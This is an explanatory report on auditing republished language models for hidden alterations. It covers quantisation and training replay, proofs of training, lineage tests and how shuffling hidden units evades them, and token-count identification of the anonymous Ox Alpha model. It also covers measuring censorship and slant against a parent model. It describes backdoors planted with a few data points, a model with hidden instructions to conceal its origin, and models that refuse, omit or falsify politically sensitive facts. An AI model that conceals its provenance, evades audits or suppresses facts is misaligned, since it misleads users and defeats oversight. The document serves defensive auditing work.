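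Checking only for large deviations would miss many fine-tuned models. Suppose that training moved every weight in the example by 0.0005. Most weights would still round to the same integer. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, about 8 per cent (0.0005/0.0063) would be close enough to a boundary to round to a different one. Each changed integer would represent a value between 0.0031 and 0.0037 away from the parent's weight, so the whole file would pass an error limit of 0.004. Comparing the stored integers with a fresh quantisation of the parent would reveal hundreds of millions of changes in an 8-billion-weight model.

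*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is an individual submission to the internet standards body IETF that was due to expire in October 2026. It proposes that whoever quantises a model sign a record containing the hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the software, along with the largest and average errors in each layer. Users would reject files whose errors exceeded a set limit. The record would tell an auditor which inputs to use for a rebuild, but checking the error limits is a poor substitute for rebuilding the file.

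A hub could run the comparison automatically when someone uploads a quantised model and names its parent, since it often stores both. This would resemble Debian's rule for new packages and would take little compute for simple rounding.

An exact match shows that the quantisation added nothing beyond rounding. Rounding can still change behaviour, as it did in Dardini and colleagues' models and perhaps in the 8-bit R1-1776, so a quantised file needs its own behavioural tests even after an exact match.

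The pension fund's analyst cannot perform this check on Harbour-8B-Finance without the unpublished full-precision fine-tune. If the analyst quantised Harbour-8B instead, any differences would confirm only that the weights had changed, which the model card already discloses. If the republisher supplied the missing version, the analyst could verify the quantisation exactly and then concentrate on the training.

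### Repeating a fine-tune

To repeat the training, the analyst would need the company filings in their original training order, the training code and settings, the random seed, and hardware details. Without special measures, the rebuilt weights would probably still differ from the published ones, and the analyst would have to decide how much difference to accept without suspecting undeclared training.

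Comparing weights within a tolerance is risky. Srivastava and colleagues cite research showing that people can forge training records when a check allows a margin of error. Donaghy and colleagues add that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, so a small difference in the training data can matter a lot.

Comparing behaviour gives the analyst more useful evidence. The analyst could run the declared recipe several times with different seeds and ask each resulting model about the state-owned bank. If all the rebuilt models discuss its bad loans in detail and the published model stays vague, the declared recipe probably doesn't explain the vagueness. If the rebuilt models are vague too, the cause lies in the declared inputs, where the analyst can look for it. This comparison works only for subjects the analyst thinks to ask about.

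Srivastava and colleagues developed a way to reproduce training exactly across different GPUs. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the final model needs and rounds after each intermediate operation, which removes most hardware differences. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that another GPU might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded. The auditor follows these recorded decisions and gets identical numbers. The researchers exactly replicated the fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights.

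The method also helps to settle disputes. Both sides save a hash of the weights at regular intervals and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure that summarises many hashes in one. If the summaries differ, the parties use binary search to find the first interval on which they disagree. A run with 80,000 saved steps would need about 17 comparisons. A judge then has to rerun only the disputed step, which is useful if a publisher denies adding anything to the training. The trainer has to cooperate, but under the rules a refusal to share a hash counts as failing the audit.

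### Training records that others can replay

Repeating a full pretraining run costs too much for almost any auditor. Gensyn, a company that builds infrastructure for distributed training, designed OPEN-1B so that people could check its training in pieces. The model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for about a month. Donaghy and colleagues published the data, the code, hashes for each step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Their software lets an auditor replay any step on a consumer GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer and check whether the result matches exactly.

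To make the training run reproducible, the developers fixed the order of every sum and the rounding of every operation. They calculated each random number directly from the seed and its position, so the hardware cannot affect it. They also fixed the sequence of training data so that it doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. Engineering problems interrupted the run, and each restart repeated some earlier steps, which let the team confirm that the hashes matched.

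Training this way was about five times slower than optimised PyTorch on the full cluster, and 6.8 times slower on a single eight-GPU machine. Partly because of this slowdown, the developers used a tenth as much data as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B scored lower on average across the benchmarks. Some of the slowdown may be avoidable. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a method that fixes the order of operations when a model generates text, which reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20 per cent. That method solves a narrower problem than reproducing training on different hardware.

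Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take more than three and a half years, judging by the original training time, so Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps. Until they have covered the whole run, some tampering may go undetected. An auditor who replays 1,000 of the 80,957 steps at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 250 falsified steps, but only a 1.2 per cent chance of finding a single one. A dishonest developer could replace the weights in one step.

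Thompson's argument also applies to OPEN-1B, whose calculations depend on RepOps, a library that Gensyn calls proprietary. If RepOps contained a fault or a hidden change, every replay could reproduce it. Replaying with a second, independently written library that follows the same rules would provide a stronger check.

DeepSeek made the software for training its V4 model deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. This would help DeepSeek repeat its own training runs, but outsiders could use it to audit the model only if they also had the training data, the code and suitable hardware.

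### Hardware attestation and proofs of training

A publisher who cannot release the training data might instead offer evidence that a particular program ran on it. One option is to run the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The processor hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a built-in key that the manufacturer vouches for. If the software also records the hashes of the training data and the finished weights, the signed statement links the software, data and weights.

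The auditor then has to trust the manufacturer and the security of every participating processor. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee disappears if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. A republisher with a motive to cheat may own the machine and have plenty of time to attack it. Protected execution also slows the work, although Srivastava and colleagues give no figure for training a language model. Sharif includes a field for evidence from a protected H100, but that evidence covers the machine that serves the model rather than the one that trained it.

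A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The publisher commits to the training data by releasing a value such as a hash, which fixes the data without revealing it. Software then expresses the training as a long series of equations and produces a proof that running the declared procedure on the committed data gives the published weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or repeating the training.

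Such proofs have been extremely slow to produce. In 2024 Srivastava and colleagues cited a system that took 22 minutes for one batch of 16 inputs with VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, one pass through 10,000 examples would take more than nine days. Newer systems may be faster, but this result gives no reason to expect a practical proof for an 8-billion-weight language model. OPEN-1B's replayable records are much stronger evidence of what an auditor can do with language models in 2026.

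### Why the data must be open too

These methods can all confirm that a publisher followed the declared procedure, but if the training examples teach a model to be vague about one bank, a perfect rebuild will also be vague about it. Levsen makes the same point about software, where a reproducible build of an insecure program is still insecure.

An exact replay rules out undisclosed data in the steps it covers, but it does not show how the disclosed data affected the model's answers. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing does not remove bias, but they overstate what it can establish when they argue that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". An auditor with access to 400 billion tokens can search them for suspicious material but cannot read them all, and slant can also result from what the developer left out.

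Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough to examine closely. The analyst could read every example in the finance model's data that mentions the state-owned bank and compare them with examples about other banks. The analyst should also find out where the answers came from. If the republisher generated them with another language model, the answers may reproduce that model's evasions even if nobody wrote an instruction to suppress anything.

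Some publishers have legitimate reasons to keep data private, such as licences or personal information. Sharif suggests publishing a single Merkle-tree hash for the entire dataset, which would let the publisher prove that a particular document is in the dataset without revealing the rest. But an auditor looking for censorship usually needs to know that the dataset contains no undisclosed examples teaching the model to evade a subject, and proofs that selected documents are present cannot establish this. An independent auditor could inspect the full dataset under a confidentiality agreement and check its hash against the one used in the rebuild, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor's judgement of what the data contained.

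## Identifying the parent model when the history is missing or doubtful

An auditor cannot rebuild a model or identify what was changed in it without knowing its parent model. Often the only evidence is the publisher's claim, and many models don't even have a model card. Parentage can also be sensitive. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the coding-tool company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

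### How a wrong reference misleads

Suppose Harbour-8B discusses a state-owned bank in full and Harbour-8B-Finance is vague about it. If Harbour-8B is the parent, someone introduced the vagueness later. But the republisher may have named the wrong parent and actually trained Quay-8B, a rival model that was already vague about the bank. In that case the finance training didn't cause the vagueness, and an analyst who trusted the stated parent would accuse the wrong company.

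A wrong reference can also hide an alteration if the reference happens to be vague about the bank too. A tampered download of Harbour-8B would hide it in the same way.

Weight comparisons also depend on having the right parent. Subtracting the parent's weights from the fine-tune's leaves only what the training changed. If the supposed parent is unrelated, the difference is roughly as large as the weights themselves and is useless for finding an edit.

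Anyone can check whether the copy is vague about the bank by asking the copy about it, without identifying the parent model. But they need to know the parent before they can call the vagueness an alteration or say who made it.

### Testing whether two models share an origin

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started from the same random initialisation, the random numbers a model's weights are set to before training. The null hypothesis, the assumption that a test may reject, is that the two sets of weights are independent because they come from separate random initialisations. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much resemblance if the null hypothesis were true.

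The tests rely on the arbitrary order of hidden units within a model's layers. Each layer contains thousands of these units, each with its own row of weights, and swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. There is therefore no reason for unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in a separately initialised one. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them, so unit 17 in a parent model will still resemble unit 17 in its child.

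The simplest test measures the distance between the two models' weights, then measures it again after each of 99 random shuffles of one model's units. If the models are related, the original order should give a smaller distance than any shuffle. With 99 shuffles the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster test that can give much lower p-values.

1. The auditor takes the same weight matrix from the same layer of both models.
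2. Software compares every row in one matrix with every row in the other, using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It then pairs the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. The software calculates how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the gap between a unit's position and its partner's.
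4. It converts r into a p-value and combines the p-values from all the layers.

If five units are paired correctly except that the last two are swapped, Σd² = 2 and r = 0.9. A jumbled pairing of 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 gives r = −0.3. A result from five units would be weak evidence, but a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values at or near the smallest the tests could produce, and the unrelated pairs did not. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent as many as Llama 2 was first trained on. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Llama 2 70B. Palmyra-Fin-70B, which has the same architecture, had a p-value of 0.539, so there was no sign that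 it came from Llama 2.

Comparing the models' output probabilities worked badly. By this measure, CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the first Llama did, even though the first Llama was trained separately.

Similar training did not produce false matches. The researchers trained two models on the same data, with different initialisations and data order, and compared them at four stages using four tests. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unsurprising among that many results.

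The p-values are valid whatever data the developers used, and they depend on assumptions about only one of the two models. An analyst who trusts the developer of Harbour-8B to have trained it in the ordinary way can therefore rule out a false match without trusting the republisher. However, a republisher who wants to hide a model's origin can make the test miss a real match by shuffling the model's hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change its answers.

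Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. In many language models, each hidden unit makes two calculations from its input, called gate and up, and multiplies the results. The auditor runs text through both models and pairs their units twice, once by the gate values and once by the up values. If the models are related, the two pairings should agree even if someone has shuffled the units, because shuffling one calculation without the other would break the model. Pairings from unrelated models agree only by chance.

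To imitate a determined evader, the researchers took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced each of its 32 blocks of hidden units, one at a time. Each replacement was twice as wide as the original block and trained from scratch to give the same outputs. The test still detected the link to Llama 2 every time. Its results behaved like p-values across 141 unrelated pairs of models, but there is no proof that they always will.

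The second test also works on parts of models. It identified which layers Meta had kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B. An auditor could use it on a republished model assembled from pieces of several others.

A tiny p-value shows that two models are related but not how. Harbour-8B-Finance could be a child of Harbour-8B, or both could descend from an earlier model. *Witness Overlap* addresses the direction of descent, and testing more candidates helps narrow down the branch.

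The definition of independence also leaves out distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A model trained from scratch on a censored model's answers may learn the same evasions, but the test will correctly report its weights as independent.

### Weight fingerprints

Other methods reduce a model's weights to a compact signature and compare signatures. The best known is HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues presented in 2024. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, HuRef multiplies certain weight matrices together and measures the cosine similarity between the products from two models. Products are harder to disguise than single matrices. For example, doubling every number in one matrix and halving every number in the next changes both matrices but not their product. However, Zhu and colleagues found other ways of rearranging a model that HuRef's tests missed and their own second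 test caught.

*modelDNA* (2026) uses samples of the weights to verify lineage and to work out what went into a merge. It comes with stored fingerprints for all the models in its benchmark, which makes searching convenient because users can compare the models without downloading them.

A fingerprint's similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) cites evidence that the weights of models with the same architecture drift towards a shared structure, which would make even unrelated models look somewhat alike. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tested whether fingerprints could distinguish a model's true descendants from decoys that had the same further training but started from a different base. It concluded that existing methods largely measured the similarity of the training text, and that a large change of subject, such as from web pages to program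 code, could easily defeat them. Its own fingerprint, which depends on the random seed, identified the true descendants in both text collections tested.

This is hard to reconcile with the Llemma result, unless the methods' different baselines explain the discrepancy. The shuffling test compares each pair of models with shuffled versions of the same pair, whereas a fixed threshold does not adjust for how the models were trained. An auditor who uses a fingerprint should at least run it on several unrelated models of the same architecture to see how they score.

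### Testing descent from outputs

If a model runs only on someone else's server, the auditor has to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a five-step test based on the observation that a fine-tuned model usually continues a text much as its parent would.

1. The auditor draws a large set of short random prompts and avoids any with an obvious continuation. Nearly every model would follow "To be or not to" with "be", so that prompt cannot tell models apart.
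2. The auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect model, the candidate parent and a set of control models, and records only the first token of each answer. Control models resemble the candidate in purpose and ability but are not ancestors of the suspect.
3. For each of the other models, the auditor calculates the share of prompts on which it gave the same token as the suspect.
4. A z-test compares the candidate's share with each control's. It divides the difference by the amount that chance would typically produce, and gives a p-value.
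5. The candidate counts as the parent only if it beats every control. Because each comparison is another opportunity for a lucky result, the auditor applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

If the auditor has several candidates, the test first finds the model that agrees most with the suspect. If that model is a control, the test identifies no parent. Otherwise, it compares that candidate with all the other models.

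Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face. One had models with 1 to 4 billion weights, from 10 pretrained models, and the other had smaller models, from 57. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the test's positive verdicts were right (precision), and it caught 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models (recall). The results with fewer prompts show a trade-off.

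| Prompts per model | Precision, A | Recall, A | Precision, B | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts can make this test less reliable, because it then picks up fainter similarities, some of which come from similar training data rather than descent. Precision was close to 100 per cent when the auditor tested one suspected parent instead of a list of candidates.

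The controls matter more than the number of prompts. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55 per cent in collection A and below 10 per cent in B, which included specialised medical and coding models. If a suspect writes code and the controls don't, any coding model will look like its parent. Including a control that descends from the candidate raises the threshold so much that the real parent may fail the test.

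The researchers also found that choosing prompts on which the known models disagreed most reduced the number needed from 3,000 to about 500 without loss of accuracy, although the formal guarantees no longer apply. They assume throughout that the publisher was not trying to evade the test, and leave open the problem of a publisher who deliberately alters the model's outputs to evade it.

### A worked case with 200 prompts

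Suppose a second pension fund can reach Harbour-8B-Finance only through a service. Its analyst runs Harbour-8B and ten control models locally and sends the same 200 random prompts to all twelve models. The finance model's first token matches Harbour-8B's on 130 prompts and the first control's on 90.

The agreement rates are 0.65 and 0.45. If we treat them as coming from two separate samples, z = (0.65 − 0.45)/√(2 × 0.55 × 0.45/200), or about 4.0. Nikolić and colleagues use this kind of calculation, which needs only the two rates and the number of prompts. But both counts come from the same 200 prompts, so they are paired, and the analyst should record how they overlap.

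| | Agrees with control | Differs from control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Harbour-8B | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Differs from Harbour-8B | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The choice between Harbour-8B and the control doesn't depend on the 70 prompts on which all three models agree or the 50 on which the finance model agrees with neither. Of the rest, 60 favour Harbour-8B and 20 favour the control. McNemar's test for paired counts gives z = (60 − 20)/√(60 + 20), or about 4.5, and a one-sided p-value of about 4 in a million.

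The same totals could have produced a different result. If the finance model had agreed with both on only 20 prompts, the split would have been 110 to 70 and z about 3.0. If it had agreed with both on 90, the split would have been 40 to 0 and z about 6.3. Readers therefore can't check the calculation if a report publishes only "130 against 90".

With ten controls, the Holm–Bonferroni method requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.005 (0.05/10), the next at most 0.0056 (0.05/9), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The closest control therefore tends to decide the outcome. Suppose one control agrees with the finance model on 118 prompts. On 36 prompts only Harbour-8B agrees with the finance model, and on 24 only the control does. Then z is about 1.5 and the p-value 0.06, so the test doesn't confirm Harbour-8B as the parent, however low the other nine p-values are.

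The analyst should then find out what that control is. If it is an undeclared fine-tune of Harbour-8B, it should not have been a control. If it is unrelated, running 1,000 prompts would give a z of about 3.5 if the proportions stayed the same, which would settle the comparison.

The raw agreement of 65 per cent means little without the controls, because two of the pretrained models in collection B agreed with each other on 64 per cent of random prompts. Even a decisive match would not rule out tampering with the finance model. Few random prompts have anything to do with the bank, so a narrow edit would hardly affect the count. This helps the test identify the parent of an edited model but makes it poor at detecting the edit.

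### Testing whether a service runs the weights it names

A service may name an open-weight model but run a quantised or fine-tuned version of it, or a different model entirely. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks for this by comparing the service's answers with answers from the published weights. The null hypothesis is that both sources produce each answer with the same probability, so a low p-value is evidence of a difference, whereas in the provenance tests it is evidence of a relationship.

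The auditor collects about ten answers to each of about 25 prompts from both the service and the reference, using the same settings. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, software counts the positions where the tokens match. It then averages these counts separately for pairs from the service, pairs from the reference, and mixed pairs. If answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average and mixed pairs match at 9, the estimated distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

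In simulations, the test detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made) with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It nearly always detected when a different model had replaced the expected one, except within the Llama family, where it detected some swaps only about three-quarters of the time.

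Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B gently on 1,000 examples and compared it with the original on prompts from Wikipedia. The test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data, even when the examples were all program code. Full fine-tuning evidently affects how a model responds on unrelated subjects, so an auditor may be able to detect retraining without guessing its topic. Direct edits that change only a few weights may affect unrelated subjects less.

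In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 offerings of four Llama models from nine providers, for less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta released, some by more than if the provider had substituted another model. Quantisation, a badly implemented setting or a hidden instruction from the operator can cause such a difference, so it is not evidence of censorship. An auditor who suspects that a subject is being suppressed can run the same test with prompts on that subject and on a comparable neutral one, and check whether the difference is larger for the first.

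*DiFR* (2025) describes a later method, the rank-based uniformity test, which takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model. The auditor uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the service's answer among the others. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so a cluster of answers at one end suggests a different model. *DiFR*'s own method has the service and the auditor use the same random seed. The reference model then reproduces the service's choices almost exactly, which leaves a dishonest provider far less room to cheat, but the auditor has to know the seed.

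### How token counts identified Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects users to models from many companies. The listing did not name the developer. The research firm CTGT discovered that the model had hidden instructions not to reveal where it came from, so asking it was no use.

Ox Alpha's developer had not hidden how many tokens each prompt used, which services generally report because they charge by the token. The count depends on the tokenizer. Tokenizers split ordinary English in similar ways but often differ on Thai, Arabic or emoji. Anyone can run the public tokenizers of known models on the same text and see which one gives matching counts.

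The service's token counts also include hidden text, such as the operator's instructions and the template's control tokens, but this adds the same number of tokens to every count. If a known tokenizer splits three prompts into 7, 12 and 31 tokens and the service reports 82, 87 and 106, the difference is always 75, so the tokenizer fits.

The independent researcher Ben Davis published his results on 21 August. According to 李's Chinese-language news article *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*, Ox Alpha's token counts on 25 prompts always differed by 75 from those of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Davis also found that Ox Alpha used exactly as many tokens as Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo on each of four test videos, while models from Alibaba and Xiaomi, and an older one from Z.ai, followed different patterns. He said he was 99 per cent certain that Ox Alpha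 belonged to the GLM-5 series.

CTGT published its own analysis on 24 August. According to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, it sent eleven probes, including Thai, Korean, Arabic, emoji and isolated Chinese characters, and all eleven counts matched the GLM-5 vocabulary. The service had other telling quirks:

- The highest setting it accepted for temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was exactly 1.0. That matched Z.ai's documented range and ruled out Google, OpenAI and xAI.
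- Users could not turn off the model's reasoning, which is also true of Z.ai's GLM-5 reasoning models.
- A badly formed request produced the same unusual error message, about incorrect role information, as the GLM models that Z.ai hosts.

CTGT also found that the model suppressed a narrow set of political topics. Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that Ox Alpha was one of its models. It released the weights as GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

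The error message and the temperature limit came from the software running the service, so they pointed to Z.ai as the host. Another company's service running the same weights might have shown neither. The token counts were evidence of the model's vocabulary, regardless of who hosted it. Together, the clues made a strong case that Z.ai was running a GLM model on its own servers, which none of them could have established alone.

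### What a tokenizer match leaves open

davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, used the same method on an earlier anonymous model and warned that it identifies a tokenizer family rather than a particular model. Companies tend to keep a tokenizer for a long time, so the counts could not have distinguished a hypothetical GLM-4.8 from a GLM-5.

Ox Alpha, which is GLM-5.3-Flash, has the same vocabulary as GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the series, but the two differ greatly in other ways. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion weights instead of 744 billion and uses a different mix of attention layers, the parts of a model that relate each token to the others. An auditor who took the vocabulary match as proof of parentage and chose GLM-5.2 as the reference could not have subtracted one model's weights from the other's.

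A developer can also train a new model from scratch with another company's published tokenizer. The counts would then match perfectly even though the two models shared no weights, so an independence test would be needed to determine whether the models are related.

Fine-tuning for censorship changes the weights but normally leaves the tokenizer alone, so token counts don't normally reveal it. Harbour-8B-Finance would match Harbour-8B on every probe whether it was trained to learn accounting terms or to avoid one bank. Even an edit to the vocabulary file can go unnoticed. HiddenLayer's change to a single entry in Phi-4's tokenizer would affect the counts, if at all, only for prompts containing that piece of text. The analyst can use token counts to decide which family to search for a reference model, but must still ask both models the same questions to find out whether the copy avoids the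 bank.

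## Measuring suppression and slant against a reference model

With Harbour-8B identified as the parent, the analyst can ask both models about the state-owned bank. A few vague answers from Harbour-8B-Finance would prove little, because it may be vague about every bank, Harbour-8B may be just as vague about this one, or the answers may have been vague by chance. A good comparison rules out all three explanations.

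### Choosing topics and matched pairs

The analyst first lists topics that someone might have a motive to suppress or slant. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, February 2026) draws its 145 questions from records of real censorship: Human Rights Watch reports, events that the Chinese government removed from social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually. For another government or a company, the analyst could start from takedown requests or lawsuits against newspapers. Lists go out of date (Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023), and no list covers everything a republisher might suppress.

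Each question on the suspected topic then needs a matched question that is similar in form and severity but doesn't touch the topic. The analyst might ask why the state-owned bank's bad loans grew last year, and then ask the same about a private bank of similar size with similar losses. If the finance model is vague about both, it has a general weakness. The pair is badly matched if the private bank's losses were routine and the state-owned bank's were a national scandal, because many models become more cautious about scandals.

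*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the news site anoni.net, describes a study of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by the security company Hirundo. Hirundo had the model write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the sentence in the prompt that named the client. Attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the apps written for a US defence contractor and 59 per cent of those written for a Chinese one. The gap must therefore be due to the client's identity or to chance, and Hirundo's statistical tests made chance unlikely. However, Hirundo had picked the task with the clearest gap from a small trial of eleven tasks, so the effect on other tasks is probably smaller.

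Choosing questions by their results can create a false difference between a copy and the reference model. If an auditor picks the questions that the copy answered worst and then counts those same answers, some of them will have been bad luck, and the copy will look worse than it is. The auditor can avoid this by using one batch of answers to choose questions and a fresh batch to measure the difference. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* selects questions on which Qwen3-32B produced the most falsehoods, which suits its purpose of testing ways to get the truth out of a model.

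The wording of the questions also matters. Pan and Xu note that calling Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist" rather than an "artist" might change how a model responds. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) turned Chinese news articles into open questions without names, dates or places, so that the wording would not steer the model. But a model trained to avoid one bank may react only to the bank's name, so the analyst should ask questions both with and without the name.

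The prompts should also include ordinary tasks. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, found that some models doing routine work inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. The pension fund would be more likely to encounter slant in a draft investment memo than in an answer to a direct political question.

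### Running both models under the same conditions

A mistake in setting up a model can look like an alteration. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, guarded against this when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, which avoided any filters or hidden instructions in Z.ai's service (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It also used Z.ai's recommended settings and chose an 8-bit version of the model because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version.

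They then reran two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), and reproduced Z.ai's published scores. This suggested that they had set up the model correctly and that quantisation had not significantly reduced its ability. Small details of the setup could have mattered, since GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on other mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for formatting answers.

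CAISI measured ability and security, not political content. Matching a published science score doesn't show that rounding left political answers unchanged. The 8-bit version of R1-1776, for example, refused topics that the 16-bit version answered. The pension fund's analyst should therefore reproduce a published score for Harbour-8B at full precision, then quantise it with the same 4-bit method used for the finance model and use that version for the comparison. The analyst should also run both models on the same hardware, with the same system prompt, length limit and temperature.

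### Repeating the questions

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that models from Chinese developers sometimes answer a sensitive question correctly and sometimes refuse, deflect or assert something false. If a copy evades a question 30 per cent of the time, a single run has a 70 per cent chance of missing the evasion, but the chance that all ten of ten runs miss it is about 3 per cent.

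Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most probable token every time, so repeating a question adds little. This is reasonable for a quick comparison, but it cannot show how often users at normal settings would see an evasion. Pan and Xu asked each question in 100 separate conversations at the recommended temperature, except with Baidu's Ernie Bot, from which they could not collect as many. They also tried other temperatures and shuffled the questions for each conversation so that no question always followed the same one.

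### Languages, users and agents

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five from the United States. All refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American models. However, Willison (2024) quoted a test of Alibaba's earlier Qwen 2 in which refusals were over 80 per cent rarer in Chinese than in English on the same questions. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model will be most restrictive in the language of the government concerned.

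Ozerov's study for Vals AI, published on 12 October 2026, varied more conditions. It tested models with hundreds of politically sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Its language comparison covers 25 models, including ten Chinese and eleven American ones. The study scored answers for "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or argued for government authority. Mixed answers scored zero.

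Most models, including American ones, gave more favourable answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger for the Chinese models. Answers in Simplified Chinese, the mainland's script, were also slightly more favourable than those in Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

Ozerov then told models that they were running inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia, Taiwan or an unspecified place. Placing the company in the United States generally made the answers less favourable to China, and some models were more favourable when it was in mainland China. The models may be guessing who the user is and answering accordingly.

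The Chinese models also typically refused less, endorsed fewer official positions and leaned less towards China when run as coding agents in two harnesses, Pi and DeepSeek's own. An agent harness is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Forcing models to answer yes or no changed some results substantially and led them to reason more often about what answer the tester expected. A quick multiple-choice test may therefore not show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

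These effects make it risky to compare a copy in one setting with its parent in another. If the analyst questioned Harbour-8B in English and the finance model in Chinese, the language alone might produce a difference. The analyst should compare the two models within each language and setting, starting with those in which the pension fund will use the finance model.

### Four things to measure

A model can withhold or distort an answer in several ways, and one overall score would hide which of them changed.

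| Measure | What counts | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An error, an empty answer, or a statement that the model cannot or will not answer | Share of answers |
| Omission | An answer that leaves out important facts | Share of key points missing, from a list written beforehand |
| False statement | A claim that reliable sources contradict | Share of answers with at least one such claim |
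| Favourable framing | Wording, emphasis or judgements that favour one party | A fixed scale, or a choice between two answers |

Pan and Xu identified refusals automatically by searching answers of up to 100 characters for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human and AI assessments over 90 per cent of the time. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

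The researchers also counted answers that were "completely inaccurate", meaning they lacked the key parts of a correct answer. This category combines omissions and false statements, which are quite different. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and said that the government managed the internet according to law. Another described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. A third type of answer disputed the question itself. For example, one model said there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist.

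BaiChuan refused the most but gave completely inaccurate answers only about 8 per cent of the time, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 per cent. DeepSeek refused less often but gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, a difference that ranking the models by refusals alone would have hidden.

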